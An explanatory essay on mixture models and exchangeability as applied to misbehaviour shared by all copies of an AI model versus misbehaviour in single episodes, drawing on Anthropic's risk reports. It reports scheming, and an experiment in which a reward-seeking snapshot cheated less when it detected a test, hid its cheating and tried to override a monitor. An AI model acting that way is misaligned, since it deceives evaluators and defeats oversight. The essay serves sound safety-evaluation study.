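# Mixture models for misalignment shared by all copies of an AI model and misbehaviour that varies by episode

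## Copies, episodes and shared weights

A mixture model is a probability model that averages several simpler distributions over an unobserved quantity. Statisticians use one when a group of outcomes shares a hidden cause, as with the patients of one surgeon or the bolts from one machine. Copies of an AI model are a clear case, because a company trains the model once and then runs it thousands of times in parallel. A fault in training therefore affects every copy, although one copy can also misbehave because of an unlucky step in a single task without the others doing so.

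Misalignment usually means a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Part of the uncertainty about it applies to all copies of the model, and part arises separately in each run. Mixture models distinguish these parts, while a single percentage for "the risk that the model misbehaves" combines them.

### What the copies share

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which fragment of text is likely to come next. It does this using its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good and the behaviour is roughly what the developer wanted. The developer freezes the weights after training, and nothing a user types normally changes them. A copy, or instance, is one running process that uses the weights. All copies of a model have identical weights, which makes them unlike a workforce, where even people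 with the same schooling differ.

Copies differ in their context, meaning everything a copy receives for its current job: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, the tools, the files and the messages so far. An episode is one bounded run of a copy on one task or conversation, and is the unit for counting misbehaviour. If a user asks a copy to repair a program, the episode starts with the request and ends when the copy hands back its work. It counts as one misbehaving episode whether the closing summary contains one false statement or three. The fleet is all copies of one model running over a stated period. A version with further training has different weights, so it belongs to a different fleet.

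*Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, emphasises what instances have in common. Claude talks with a large number of people at once, so a habit of nudging users towards its own views could affect society far more than one person with the same habit, and a lie that looks justified in one conversation can damage trust in Claude everywhere. A response on Windows on Theory, *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), emphasises that instances are separate. They have disjoint contexts and no common memory, and many exist only for one subtask, without information about where it fits. The post concludes that a model can see much less of how people use it than a human employee could, and that the model's behaviour is therefore not the only avenue for safety, and not necessarily the main one.

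These descriptions are compatible. Two calculators with the same design fault give the same wrong answer without exchanging any signals. Separate memories make it harder for copies to coordinate, but don't make them less likely to fail in the same way.

### Why the same prompt can end differently

Copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently even in identical contexts. A language model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A sampling routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. If, at some point in a programming task, the model gives 97% probability to a token that opens an honest account of a failed test and 3% to a token that opens a claim of success, about three runs in a hundred will start on the false claim.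 Because each token becomes part of the context for the next, one early draw can determine the direction of the rest of the text.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. High values spread the probability over more tokens, low values concentrate it, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even at zero, the same prompt often produces different text on commercial services. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

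Thinking Machines argue that the same prompt can produce different texts because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. They demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results differed by as much as 1,669, which is small beside the terms involved, since each result is a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million. When two tokens are almost tied for first place, a tiny discrepancy is enough to swap them, and the texts differ from then on. Many engineers had instead blamed the parallel cores of graphics chips, which may finish in a different order on each run, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times on such a chip gives the same bits each time.

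No information leaks from one user's request into another's. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to the user. Engineers can remove this variation by rewriting the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. Episodes in a real fleet would still differ because their contexts differ.

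Small chances at each step accumulate over an episode. If an agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as answering in text) works through 20 steps with a 0.05% chance of a forbidden action at each, the chance of at least one forbidden action in the episode is 1 − 0.9995²⁰, or about 1%. The weights fix the probabilities for a given context, and random sampling determines which action the agent takes.

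### A known coin and a coin from a bag

Take a bent coin that everyone knows to land heads 1% of the time. One toss of it is a Bernoulli trial, a random experiment with exactly two possible outcomes. The number of heads in a fixed number of tosses is a binomial count. With *n* tosses and a probability *p* of heads at each, the chance of exactly *k* heads is

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

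where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tosses come up heads. In 100 tosses of the bent coin, the chance of no heads is about 37%, of exactly one head again about 37%, and of three or more about 8%.

That formula relies on independence. Two events are independent when learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities, so the probability of two heads in two tosses of the bent coin is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand.

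A bag holds a hundred coins, of which 99 have tails on both faces and one has heads on both. Somebody draws a coin without looking and tosses it repeatedly. The first toss comes up heads with probability 1%, as before, but if it does, the coin must be the two-headed one and every later toss will also come up heads. The tosses are no longer independent for an observer who has not seen the coin, but they are independent given which coin was drawn, because somebody who knows the coin learns nothing more about the next toss from the last one.

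The tosses are also evidence about the coin. A prior is a probability before the evidence, and a posterior is the probability after it. To see the posterior move by degrees, put a fair coin in the bag in place of the two-headed one. The prior probability of having drawn it is 1%. If the first toss lands tails, which the fair coin does half the time and the others always do, the posterior is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.5%.

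Ten tails in a row bring it down to about one in 100,000. A single head brings it to certainty.

### Two readings of a one per cent risk

The claim that each copy of a model has a 1% chance of misbehaving may mean that every episode has a separate 1% chance of misbehaviour, like a toss of the bent coin. Or it may mean that there is a 1% chance that training produced a model that always misbehaves, and a 99% chance that it produced one that never does. In the second case, training is the draw from the bag, the weights are the coin, and each episode is a toss of that coin.

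The two readings differ in the misbehaviour rate θ, which is the probability that the model misbehaves in a random episode, given its weights and a stated distribution of contexts. On the separate-draws reading, θ is known to be 0.01. On the single-draw reading, θ is either 0 or 1, with a 1% probability that it is 1. Averaging θ over any uncertainty about it gives the marginal probability of misbehaviour in one episode, which is 0.01 on both readings.

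| | Separate 1% draw in every episode | 1% chance that the model always misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| One given episode misbehaves | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of misbehaving episodes in 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Two given episodes both misbehave | 0.01% | 1% |
| No misbehaviour in 100 episodes | 37% | 99% |
| All 100 episodes misbehave | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |
| Next episode misbehaves, after one that did | 1% | 100% |
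| Next episode misbehaves, after one that did not | 1% | 0% |

Both readings give the same expected number of bad episodes, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked. So if harm is proportional to the number of bad episodes and only the average loss matters, the two readings are interchangeable and a more elaborate model is unnecessary.

That condition often fails. Suppose an operator has one copy write a program and a second copy of the same model check it, and harm follows only if both misbehave. If misbehaviour is drawn separately for each copy, the check cuts the risk from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. If a single draw covers every copy, the check doesn't reduce the risk at all, because the second copy misbehaves whenever the first does. After a first incident, an operator who assumes separate draws can treat it as bad luck, at a rate already allowed for,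 while one who assumes a single draw has reason to shut down every copy.

On the single-draw reading, the weights are fixed once training is over, so the 1% is a degree of belief about a settled fact, like the probability assigned to a coin that has been drawn from the bag but not yet looked at. The 1% of the bent coin is instead a long-run frequency. An evaluator can measure a 1% rate of misbehaviour directly by running many episodes of one model in contexts like those of deployment. The same method can't measure a 1% chance that the model is bad through and through, because on that hypothesis the model misbehaves in every episode or in none. That estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as experience with other models or an argument about training.

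Both readings are extremes, and the pure single-draw case is hardly credible as a description of a real model, because one clean episode rules out a model that always misbehaves. A bad model that passes testing might misbehave in only a fraction of its episodes, or only in contexts that the tests left out. A sound model also misbehaves occasionally. If there is a 0.5% chance that training produced a model that always misbehaves, and the model otherwise misbehaves at random in 0.5% of episodes, the marginal probability of misbehaviour in one episode is 0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.005, which is again about 1%. Infinitely many such combinations give the same probability for one episode but different probabilities for nearly every outcome that involves more than one.

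Companies now run enough agents at once for this disagreement to matter in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Soni's Reuters report on the release, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform. If all of them ran on one set of weights and each was working on one episode, a 1% risk could mean about 300 misbehaving agents at any moment if misbehaviour varies by episode, or a 1% chance that all 30,000 misbehave and a 99% chance that none do if all copies share it. The figure does not show how many different models the agents ran on. If they ran on several, agents on the same model would share all of their weights, but a fault in one model might not be present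 in another.

Anthropic also screens every action before an agent carries it out. Soni reports that the company blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its agents made that month, or more than 21,000 decisions. A cautious screen will also stop harmless actions, so a block does not prove misbehaviour. The average rate would be the same whether the blocks were spread thinly across all the agents or came mostly from one faulty model.

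## What it means for misalignment to lie in the weights

All copies of a model have the same weights, so any fault in the weights from training is present in every copy, though it may affect the behaviour of only a few. For example, one model might give false reports in one task out of a hundred, whatever the task, while another gives them only when a certain phrase appears in a file. Both faults lie in the weights, and telling them apart requires describing how behaviour varies with a copy's input.

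### Disposition as a function of context

A model's disposition is the function *d* that gives, for every possible context *c*, the probability *d*(*c*) that a copy will misbehave in an episode when it receives *c*. What counts as misbehaviour, such as claiming that a failed test passed, is fixed in advance, as are the sampling settings. The weights then determine *d*, so it is the same for every copy, and further training can change it.

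In a long episode, some of the context depends on the copy's own actions, as when it opens a file or a user answers its question. The definition stays exact if *c* includes how tools and users would respond to anything the copy might do, so that the only remaining randomness comes from sampling.

A disposition is defined even for contexts that nobody has supplied, much as a glass is fragile whether or not anybody drops it. Philosophers treat abilities similarly. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) concerns generic capabilities, or what a model can do without reference to a particular time. A disposition likewise belongs to the model rather than to any one episode.

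The misbehaviour rate θ compresses this function into one number by averaging it:

θ = Σ *q*(*c*) × *d*(*c*),

where the sum runs over all contexts and *q*(*c*) is the share of episodes that have context *c*. Changing *q* changes θ even though the weights stay the same. Suppose a model reports falsely in 0.1% of ordinary programming tasks and in 20% of tasks whose tests are impossible to pass. If 1% of users' tasks are impossible, θ is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.3%. If an evaluator builds a test set in which half the tasks are impossible, θ is about 10%. Both figures are correct, each for its own distribution.

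Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the choice of contexts can change a measured rate of misbehaviour. It concerns cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first found three cases in roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set that the scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found no further case of similar severity, which puts the rate at about one in 120 million. Several models produced these transcripts, so neither rate is the θ of one set of weights, but the more than 2,500-fold difference comes almost entirely from which contexts were searched. All four incidents happened in evaluations by the same partner, where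 the instructions described a simulation and a misconfiguration had left a connection to the real internet. In the wider search, a first-stage filter for signs of internet access picked out only 9.2 million transcripts.

Audits that search for failures have the opposite bias. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies from one such search, because the investigators were looking for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. A lower rate for another model may only mean that the investigators didn't find the setup in which that model fails most readily. Such an audit can find contexts where *d*(*c*) is high, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in users' episodes.

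### Four models with the same one per cent

Four imaginary models each have a 1% marginal probability of misbehaviour in a random episode.

The *random-error model* has *d*(*c*) = 0.01 in every context. All copies share this probability, and sampling determines the outcome independently in each episode. A copy therefore misbehaves in a second episode with probability 1%, regardless of what happened in the first and whether the context is the same.

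The *triggered model* always misbehaves in certain contexts, which make up 1% of those it receives, and never in others. A trigger might be a particular file format, or an instruction whose two parts conflict. All copies share the same triggers, and only the context changes between episodes. If an evaluator repeats a context that led to misbehaviour, the model misbehaves again every time, but the probability of misbehaviour in a new context picked at random is still 1%.

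In the *all-or-nothing model*, training has a 1% chance of producing a model with *d*(*c*) = 1 in every context, and otherwise produces one with *d*(*c*) = 0 in every context. This corresponds to the single draw from the bag of coins. After training, every episode has the same outcome, regardless of the copy or context, and chance plays no further part until the company trains another model.

At the start of each conversation, the *persona model* samples a persona, a consistent character with its own manner and aims. Every copy has the same 1% chance of sampling a bad one. Suppose every conversation contains ten tasks and each task counts as an episode. If the first task goes wrong, so do the other nine, but a new conversation again has a 1% chance of starting badly. The disposition accounts for this persistence because the context of each later task includes the earlier messages. It is 0.01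 for an opening context, 1 for a context that already contains the bad persona's replies, and 0 for one that contains a good persona's.

| | Random-error | Triggered | All-or-nothing | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What copies share | A 1% chance in every context | The list of triggers | The outcome of training | A 1% chance of a bad start |
| What varies | Sampling in each episode | The context | Nothing, until the next training run | The persona, once per conversation |
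| After a bad episode, the same context from the start | 1% | 100% | 100% | 1%, if it was an opening context |
| After a bad episode, an unrelated new conversation | 1% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| After a bad episode, the next task in the same conversation | 1% | 100% if the trigger is still present | 100% | 100% |

An evaluator who runs each context only once can't distinguish the random-error model from the triggered one, because both would produce about ten failures in 1,000 contexts drawn at random. If the evaluator reruns each of the ten failing contexts ten times, the random-error model fails in about one of the 100 new runs and the triggered model fails in all of them. The evaluator has to follow conversations past their first task to recognise the persona model.

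If an operator in deployment starts 100 copies with the same instructions and files, a triggered model fails in all 100 or in none, just like the all-or-nothing model. Across 100 unrelated contexts, it behaves like the random-error model.

Running many episodes would reveal the 1% for every model except the all-or-nothing one, whose 1% describes the training process.

### The definitions in Anthropic's risk report

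Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), one of its periodic assessments of catastrophic risks from its models, defines misalignment as a "latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces this definition in *Anthropic Risk Report* and paraphrases others from the same section. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, and if it influences the output or plausibly could. The computation doesn't have to be observable. For example, if a model schemes within a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one token, that computation is misaligned even if the resulting text looks harmless.

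This definition applies to computations inside the model, which are smaller units than episodes. Misalignment in this sense and misbehaviour can therefore occur separately. A copy that considers sabotage but refrains because a monitor might catch it has performed a misaligned computation, even though an evaluator would count the episode as clean. A copy can also do harm through an honest mistake. Mowshowitz relays a point from Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher, that an AI can create something misaligned without having been misaligned itself if it is careless in setting up other agents or training a new model.

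Let a second function, *m*(*c*), be the probability that context *c* leads to a misaligned computation inside the model at some point in the episode. Evaluators can estimate *d*(*c*) by counting how often the model misbehaves, provided they can recognise misbehaviour. Estimating *m*(*c*) would require tools for reading the model's internal calculations, and sufficiently powerful ones may not exist yet, a possibility the definition allows for.

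In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, a model is *coherently* misaligned if its computations serve some goal or set of preferences that its developers would reject. *Pervasive* misalignment occurs over a broad range of inputs, though not necessarily all, and would probably appear during training or evaluation. Misalignment is *context-dependent* if it occurs only under conditions so narrow that training and evaluation could plausibly miss them.

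The bad outcome of the all-or-nothing model is clearly pervasive, and a triggered model with rare triggers is clearly context-dependent. The other two imaginary models fit these labels less well. A random-error model, for example, can fail in any context but seldom does. Breadth (the share of contexts in which failure is possible) and height (how likely failure is in those contexts) are separate features of a disposition, and "pervasive" mainly describes breadth.

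In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic discussed "coherent" goals alongside "context-dependent" misalignment. In April, in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, it defined the two as ends of a spectrum. A coherently misaligned assistant is well described as one broadly consistent misaligned agent, and misaligned computations help cause most of its actions. A context-dependently misaligned assistant is better described as several sub-agents, at least one of them misaligned, that emerge under different conditions. As a rough measure of coherence, Anthropic proposed the fraction of the input space that leads to misaligned computations.

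That measure combines whether the misaligned computations serve a goal with how widely they occur, which are separate questions in the August definitions. A model that flatters every user could be pervasively misaligned without pursuing any goal, and a model could also pursue a definite goal only after one rare trigger. Like θ, a "fraction of the input space" has to be defined relative to a distribution over inputs, because most possible strings of text are gibberish that no user will ever type.

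### Scheming models and scheming instances

In writing on AI risk, scheming usually means pretending to be aligned during training and testing in order to gain power later. Many discussions treat it as a property that a trained model either has or lacks, and treat the probability of scheming as the probability that training produces a schemer. This resembles the all-or-nothing model, although a schemer would behave well whenever that served its plan. Anthropic's August definition starts instead from a single computation in a single context, and describes a whole model only by how widely such computations occur.

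The difference matters because some instances of a model might scheme while others don't. Copies with identical weights can behave differently, as in the triggered and persona models, because their contexts and sampling results differ. If a few copies were trying to seize control while many equally capable copies were trying to help their users, the developer could use the helpful copies to monitor the others. But if every copy schemed, the monitors would be scheming too. The claim that "the model schemes" therefore omits important information unless it specifies in which contexts.

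### When the trigger is the absence of a test

Mowshowitz objects that the context in "context-dependent" misalignment could be the model's confidence that it is not in training or an evaluation, or a position where it has enough leverage to gain a lot by misbehaving. He therefore doubts that the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is real, or that it should reassure anyone much. He thinks context-dependent misalignment might be nearly as dangerous as the pervasive kind, and possibly more so.

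Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its context contains no sign of a test, and only then. If 1% of an evaluator's contexts and 95% of contexts in deployment lack such signs, θ is 1% in testing and 95% in deployment. Whether the same disposition is narrow or broad therefore depends on the distribution of contexts.

According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Anthropic has already produced something like this in an experiment, by training an early snapshot of its model Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward, meaning a high score from whatever grades its work. On a set of programming tasks called ImpossibleCode, the trained snapshot cheated significantly less when the setup presented the task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that restraint was the desired behaviour. Before this training, the change of framing made no significant difference. When the context announced a check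 for cheating, the trained snapshot often tried to hide what it had done or to override the monitor. When nothing in the context suggested a grader, it looked fairly well aligned. Because Anthropic produced this disposition deliberately, the experiment is evidence that a model can respond to tests in this way, but little evidence of how often ordinary training leads to it.

The objection is valid against any attempt to classify a model from test results alone. It also applies to defining pervasive misalignment partly by the expectation that testing would reveal it, because a model could be misaligned across nearly all real use and still pass. Anthropic concedes some of this in the August report, which lists as a limitation that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

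Breadth is still a meaningful property once somebody states the distribution, and it still matters for the same reasons. In its April assessment, Anthropic argued that broad misalignment is usually more severe because a larger set of triggering inputs is more likely to include the best opportunities for harm, allows many small harmful actions to add up, and may let copies cooperate across contexts. Agents that misbehave only rarely can still audit one another, provided their failures are independent. But broad misalignment is easier to find, because testers are more likely to come across an input that triggers it. A narrowly misaligned model may pass even hostile tests because it is aligned on nearly all of them, so Anthropic relies more on monitoring and on trial use inside the company for narrow misalignment.

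A model that misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test is as dangerous in deployment as a broadly misaligned model and as hard to find in testing as a narrowly misaligned one. Almost every copy in real use would be affected at once, so for predicting what a fleet will do, it belongs with the all-or-nothing model. A developer who classifies it as "context-dependent", and therefore assumes that the harm will be rare, has used the wrong distribution.

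The internal definition of misalignment also distinguishes between two models whose visible behaviour could be identical. One might look for signs of a test and behave well to avoid discovery. Its calculations are then misaligned during the test as well, so *m*(*c*) is high almost everywhere even though *d*(*c*) is zero in tests. The other might have learned good habits from text that looks like a test and bad habits from text that doesn't, without any aim of deceiving anyone, so its *m*(*c*) is low during the test. In Anthropic's terms, the first model is pervasively misaligned and the second is not. Testing with contexts copied faithfully from real use would catch either model, provided the misbehaviour is recognisable, because the copies would contain no sign of a test.

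## Exchangeability and independence given the weights

Forecasting a fleet's behaviour requires the probabilities of whole patterns of outcomes, such as two failures in a row or none in a thousand episodes. These are easy to calculate for the coins in the bag, because the tosses are independent once we know which coin it is. The same method works for copies of an AI model under conditions that often, but not always, hold in practice. The key condition is exchangeability, which a theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti connects with independence.

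### Three episodes in any order

Let *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃ each be 1 if the corresponding episode misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. Events are exchangeable if reordering or relabelling them doesn't change their joint probability. For three episodes, the pattern 1, 0, 0 must have the same probability as 0, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1, and the three patterns in which two episodes misbehave must also be equally probable. An evaluator with exchangeable beliefs therefore gives each pattern a probability that depends only on how many episodes misbehave.

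Episodes that misbehave independently, each with probability 1%, satisfy this condition, because the probability of a pattern is a product and the order of the factors doesn't matter. But exchangeable episodes need not be independent. Suppose training had a 2% chance of producing a flawed model, which misbehaves at random in half of its episodes, and a 98% chance of producing a sound one, which never misbehaves. A single episode again has a 1% chance of misbehaviour.

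| Pattern of three episodes | Independent, 1% each | 2% chance of a flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 97.03% | 98.25% |
| One failure, in a given position | 0.98% | 0.25% |
| Two failures, in given positions | 0.0099% | 0.25% |
| Three failures | 0.0001% | 0.25% |

Episodes are exchangeable in both columns, because the probability in each row applies to every order of the outcomes, but they are independent only in the first column. In that column, the second episode's probability of failure stays at 1% if the first episode fails. In the second column it rises to 50%, because only the flawed model ever fails, so a failure in the first episode shows that the model is flawed.

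Independence does not guarantee exchangeability either. If the first two episodes run on a model with a known failure rate of 0.5% and the third on one with a known rate of 2%, the outcomes are independent, but the pattern 0, 0, 1 is about four times as likely as 1, 0, 0.

### De Finetti's theorem

An infinite sequence is exchangeable if every finite part of it is. Around 1930, de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no events is a mixture of sequences of independent events. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the theorem as follows. There is a unique probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every *n*, a particular pattern of *n* outcomes with *k* failures has the probability

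P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the pattern when episodes fail independently at the rate θ, and μ is the weight on each possible rate. If only a few rates are possible, the integral is a weighted sum. In the last column of the table, μ puts 0.98 on θ = 0 and 0.02 on θ = 0.5, so the pattern 1, 1, 0 has probability 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5³, or 0.25%. Because μ is unique, two evaluators who agree about the probability of every pattern must also agree about μ. The converse of the theorem also holds, since any such mixture is exchangeable because the expression inside the integral depends on the pattern only through *n* and *k*.

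The proof in Imperial College London's lecture notes *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* treats episodes as draws from an urn. The first *n* episodes are part of a much longer run of *N*, of which *K* fail. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of those *K* failures equally likely, so the first *n* episodes behave like *n* draws without replacement from an urn with *K* red balls and *N* − *K* white ones. Each draw changes the composition of the urn, but by less in a larger urn. If 1% of the balls are red, the chance that the first two draws are both red is zero in an urn of 100 balls, 0.0090% in an urn of 1,000 and 0.0099% in an urn of 10,000. As the urn grows, the chance approaches 0.01%, the value for independent draws.

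Nobody knows *K* in advance, so the probability of a pattern is an average over the possible values of *K*. As *N* grows, the distribution of the fraction *K*/*N* approaches μ. The proof therefore also lets us interpret θ as the fraction of failures in an infinite sequence of episodes.

A mixture can't make episodes negatively correlated, as Kerns and Székely (2006) show in *Definetti’s Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*. Given θ, two episodes both fail with probability θ², so the overall probability that both fail is the mean of θ². If the episodes were independent, it would be the square of the mean of θ. The first quantity minus the second is the variance of θ, which is never negative.

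The intraclass correlation ρ is that variance divided by the variance of a single outcome. Here it is the correlation between two episodes that share the same weights. If misbehaviour is drawn separately in every episode with probability 1%, θ doesn't vary and ρ is 0. If there is a 1% chance that the model always misbehaves and a 99% chance that it never does, ρ is 1. With the table's 2% chance of a flawed model, ρ is 0.0049/0.0099, or about 0.49. The marginal probability of misbehaviour is 1% in all three cases.

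### When the sequence is finite

The theorem can fail for finite sequences, and every real fleet runs a finite number of episodes. Suppose a scheduler has two tasks, one of which contains a trigger, and assigns them at random to two copies of the triggered model. Exactly one copy misbehaves. The patterns 1, 0 and 0, 1 each have probability one half, so the outcomes are exchangeable.

No mixture can reproduce a case in which exactly one of two copies always misbehaves. The probability that both misbehave, the mean of θ², would have to be zero, so θ would have to be 0 with certainty. The probability that neither misbehaves, the mean of (1 − θ)², would also have to be zero, which requires θ to be 1 with certainty. Gavalakis and colleagues credit this two-event example to the statistician Persi Diaconis.

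Kerns and Székely prove that a formula like de Finetti's holds for every finite exchangeable sequence if some of the weights may be negative. For the two copies, they put a weight of −½ on θ = 0, −½ on θ = 1 and 2 on θ = ½. The probability that both misbehave is then −½ × 1 + 2 × ¼, or zero, as it should be. But the weight on θ = 0 can't be anyone's degree of belief that training produced a model that never misbehaves, because degrees of belief can't be negative.

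The two copies have a correlation of −1, and longer sequences allow much less. If each of *n* exchangeable events has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total number of failures is

*n*σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

The variance of the total can't be negative, so ρ is at least −1/(*n* − 1). Bassan and Scarsini (1998), in *Finite row-column exchangeable arrays*, trace this bound to de Finetti and prove that the correlation equals it exactly when the total is constant. The lowest possible correlation is −½ among three copies and would be about −0.00003 among the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform. Even a correlation this small can matter for the total. If a scheduler gives triggers to exactly 300 of 30,000 copies of the triggered model, exactly 300 will misbehave, whereas independent draws with the same mean would usually give a total between 265 and 335.

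*Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), by Diaconis and David Freedman, bounds how far a finite exchangeable sequence can be from a mixture. It compares the first *s* of *n* exchangeable outcomes with the closest mixture, and defines the distance between them as twice the largest difference in the probability of any event. If each outcome can take *c* values, the distance is at most 2*cs*/*n*. For yes-or-no outcomes that is 4*s*/*n*, so some mixture gives every event a probability within 2*s*/*n* of the correct one. For 100 episodes out of 30,000, the error is at most two thirds of a percentage point. A second bound on the distance, *s*(*s* − 1)/*n*, holds for any number of possible values and is tighter for yes-or-no outcomes if *s* is below five.

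These are worst cases. Suppose that 10 of an evaluator's 1,000 test contexts contain triggers, and that she runs 100 contexts chosen at random without repeats. The triggered model passes all 100 with probability 34.7%, compared with 36.6% if repeats were allowed. The difference is under two percentage points, while the bound allows up to 20.

But neither rate of approximation can be improved in general. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) restates Diaconis and Freedman's result that, for an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, the distance between drawing with and without replacement grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn drawn. Kerns and Székely add that for outcomes of any kind, the bound allows an error of more than 50 percentage points even for a sample of 12 from a sequence of 100.

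A mixture is therefore a good approximation when the episodes are a small part of a longer exchangeable sequence. For a closed batch that an evaluator runs to the end, the urn is the exact model, and the unknown is the total number of failures in the batch instead of a rate θ.

### Copies of one model

For AI copies, the mixture follows from how the software works, without de Finetti's theorem. It requires that the weights stay fixed, so every episode has the same disposition *d*; that each episode's context *c* is drawn independently from one distribution *q*; and that each run has its own random seed, the number that starts the sampling routine's random-number generator.

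Under these conditions, the probability that two episodes both misbehave, given the weights, is

Σ Σ *q*(*c*) *d*(*c*) × *q*(*c*′) *d*(*c*′) = θ²,

where the sums run over the contexts *c* and *c*′ of the two episodes. By the same reasoning, a pattern of *n* episodes with *k* failures has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Averaging over the possible weights gives de Finetti's integral, in which μ is the distribution of θ that follows from the evaluator's uncertainty about the weights. The derivation holds for two episodes as well as for a billion, so it needs no endless sequence. It does fail if copies influence one another through messages, or if groups of episodes share files or instructions.

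The theorem also covers people who know none of this, such as a customer of a commercial AI service who has never heard of seeds. If she sees no reason to distinguish one episode from another, however many more she runs, and her probabilities are consistent, they must equal those of somebody who believes in one unknown failure rate and has a prior over its value. She therefore can't treat the copies as interchangeable and also expect a failure by one to make failure by the next less likely. The theorem assumes an endless sequence of episodes, which is easier to accept for software than for patients or bolts because an operator can always start another copy.

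Exchangeability also allows her to learn from experience. The essay *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* contrasts it with plain independence, under which a hundred red marbles in a row would be no evidence about the next marble's colour. After a hundred failures, almost nobody would still predict a 1% chance of failure in the next episode, so people who call copies independent usually mean independent given the weights.

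Learning about one group of episodes from another requires a further condition. Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’*, uses exchangeability and "ignorability" to derive predictions for a member of a population outside the sample. Ignorability means roughly that the selection of the sample has no bearing on the outcomes. If a model recognises tests, its test results no longer support predictions about deployment, even if the test episodes are exchangeable with each other.

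### Whether θ is a fact about the weights

De Finetti didn't think that a quantity like θ existed. The blog post *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces his 1974 preface, in which he wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and classed belief in objective probability with belief in the cosmic ether and in witches. On this view, an evaluator has only degrees of belief about episodes, and θ is a convenient device for writing down exchangeable beliefs. The statistician David Spiegelhalter argues similarly, in a passage quoted in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), that a numerical probability is built from judgements and often doubtful assumptions, and in most circumstances doesn't even estimate a true underlying quantity.

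This position is harder to defend for AI models. The weights are a file, and anyone who has it could in principle compute *d*(*c*) by adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that count as misbehaviour. Once somebody specifies *q*, θ is as definite as the fraction of red balls in an urn. Two evaluators with different priors are then estimating the same number, and one estimate can be closer to it than the other.

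A follower of de Finetti could reply that random-number generators are deterministic, so each outcome follows from the seed. On this account, *d*(*c*) is the fraction of seeds that lead to misbehaviour, and it is a probability only if the evaluator judges all seeds equally likely. That is correct, but the follower has then accepted that the fraction is a physical fact about the weights and the software, whatever anyone believes about it. This is the point that matters for testing.

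The physical reading is less secure for *q*. The weights don't determine what tasks users will bring next month, so the θ of a future deployment is partly a forecast about users, even for someone who understands the model perfectly. On either reading, μ expresses the evaluator's uncertainty about the weights.

The two readings differ most when somebody doubts that episodes are exchangeable. On the physical reading, this is an engineering question that records of model versions, prompts and seeds can often settle. On the subjective reading, exchangeability is a judgement that a reasonable person may decline to make. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a related worry about the theorem, which seems to him to assume that rational degrees of belief are symmetrical in a way that they shouldn't be. For instance, an evaluator who suspects that a provider swaps models can rationally consider a hundred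 clean episodes followed by a hundred bad ones more likely than a particular jumbled sequence of the same 200 outcomes, which means her beliefs aren't exchangeable.

### Copies with different roles or permissions

Many systems give copies of one model different jobs or permissions. One copy writes code and another reviews it, or one can delete files that another can only read. Swapping the labels of two coders doesn't change the joint probability of misbehaviour, but swapping a coder with a reviewer might. Statisticians would call misbehaviour by these copies partially exchangeable, meaning exchangeable within each group but not necessarily between groups.

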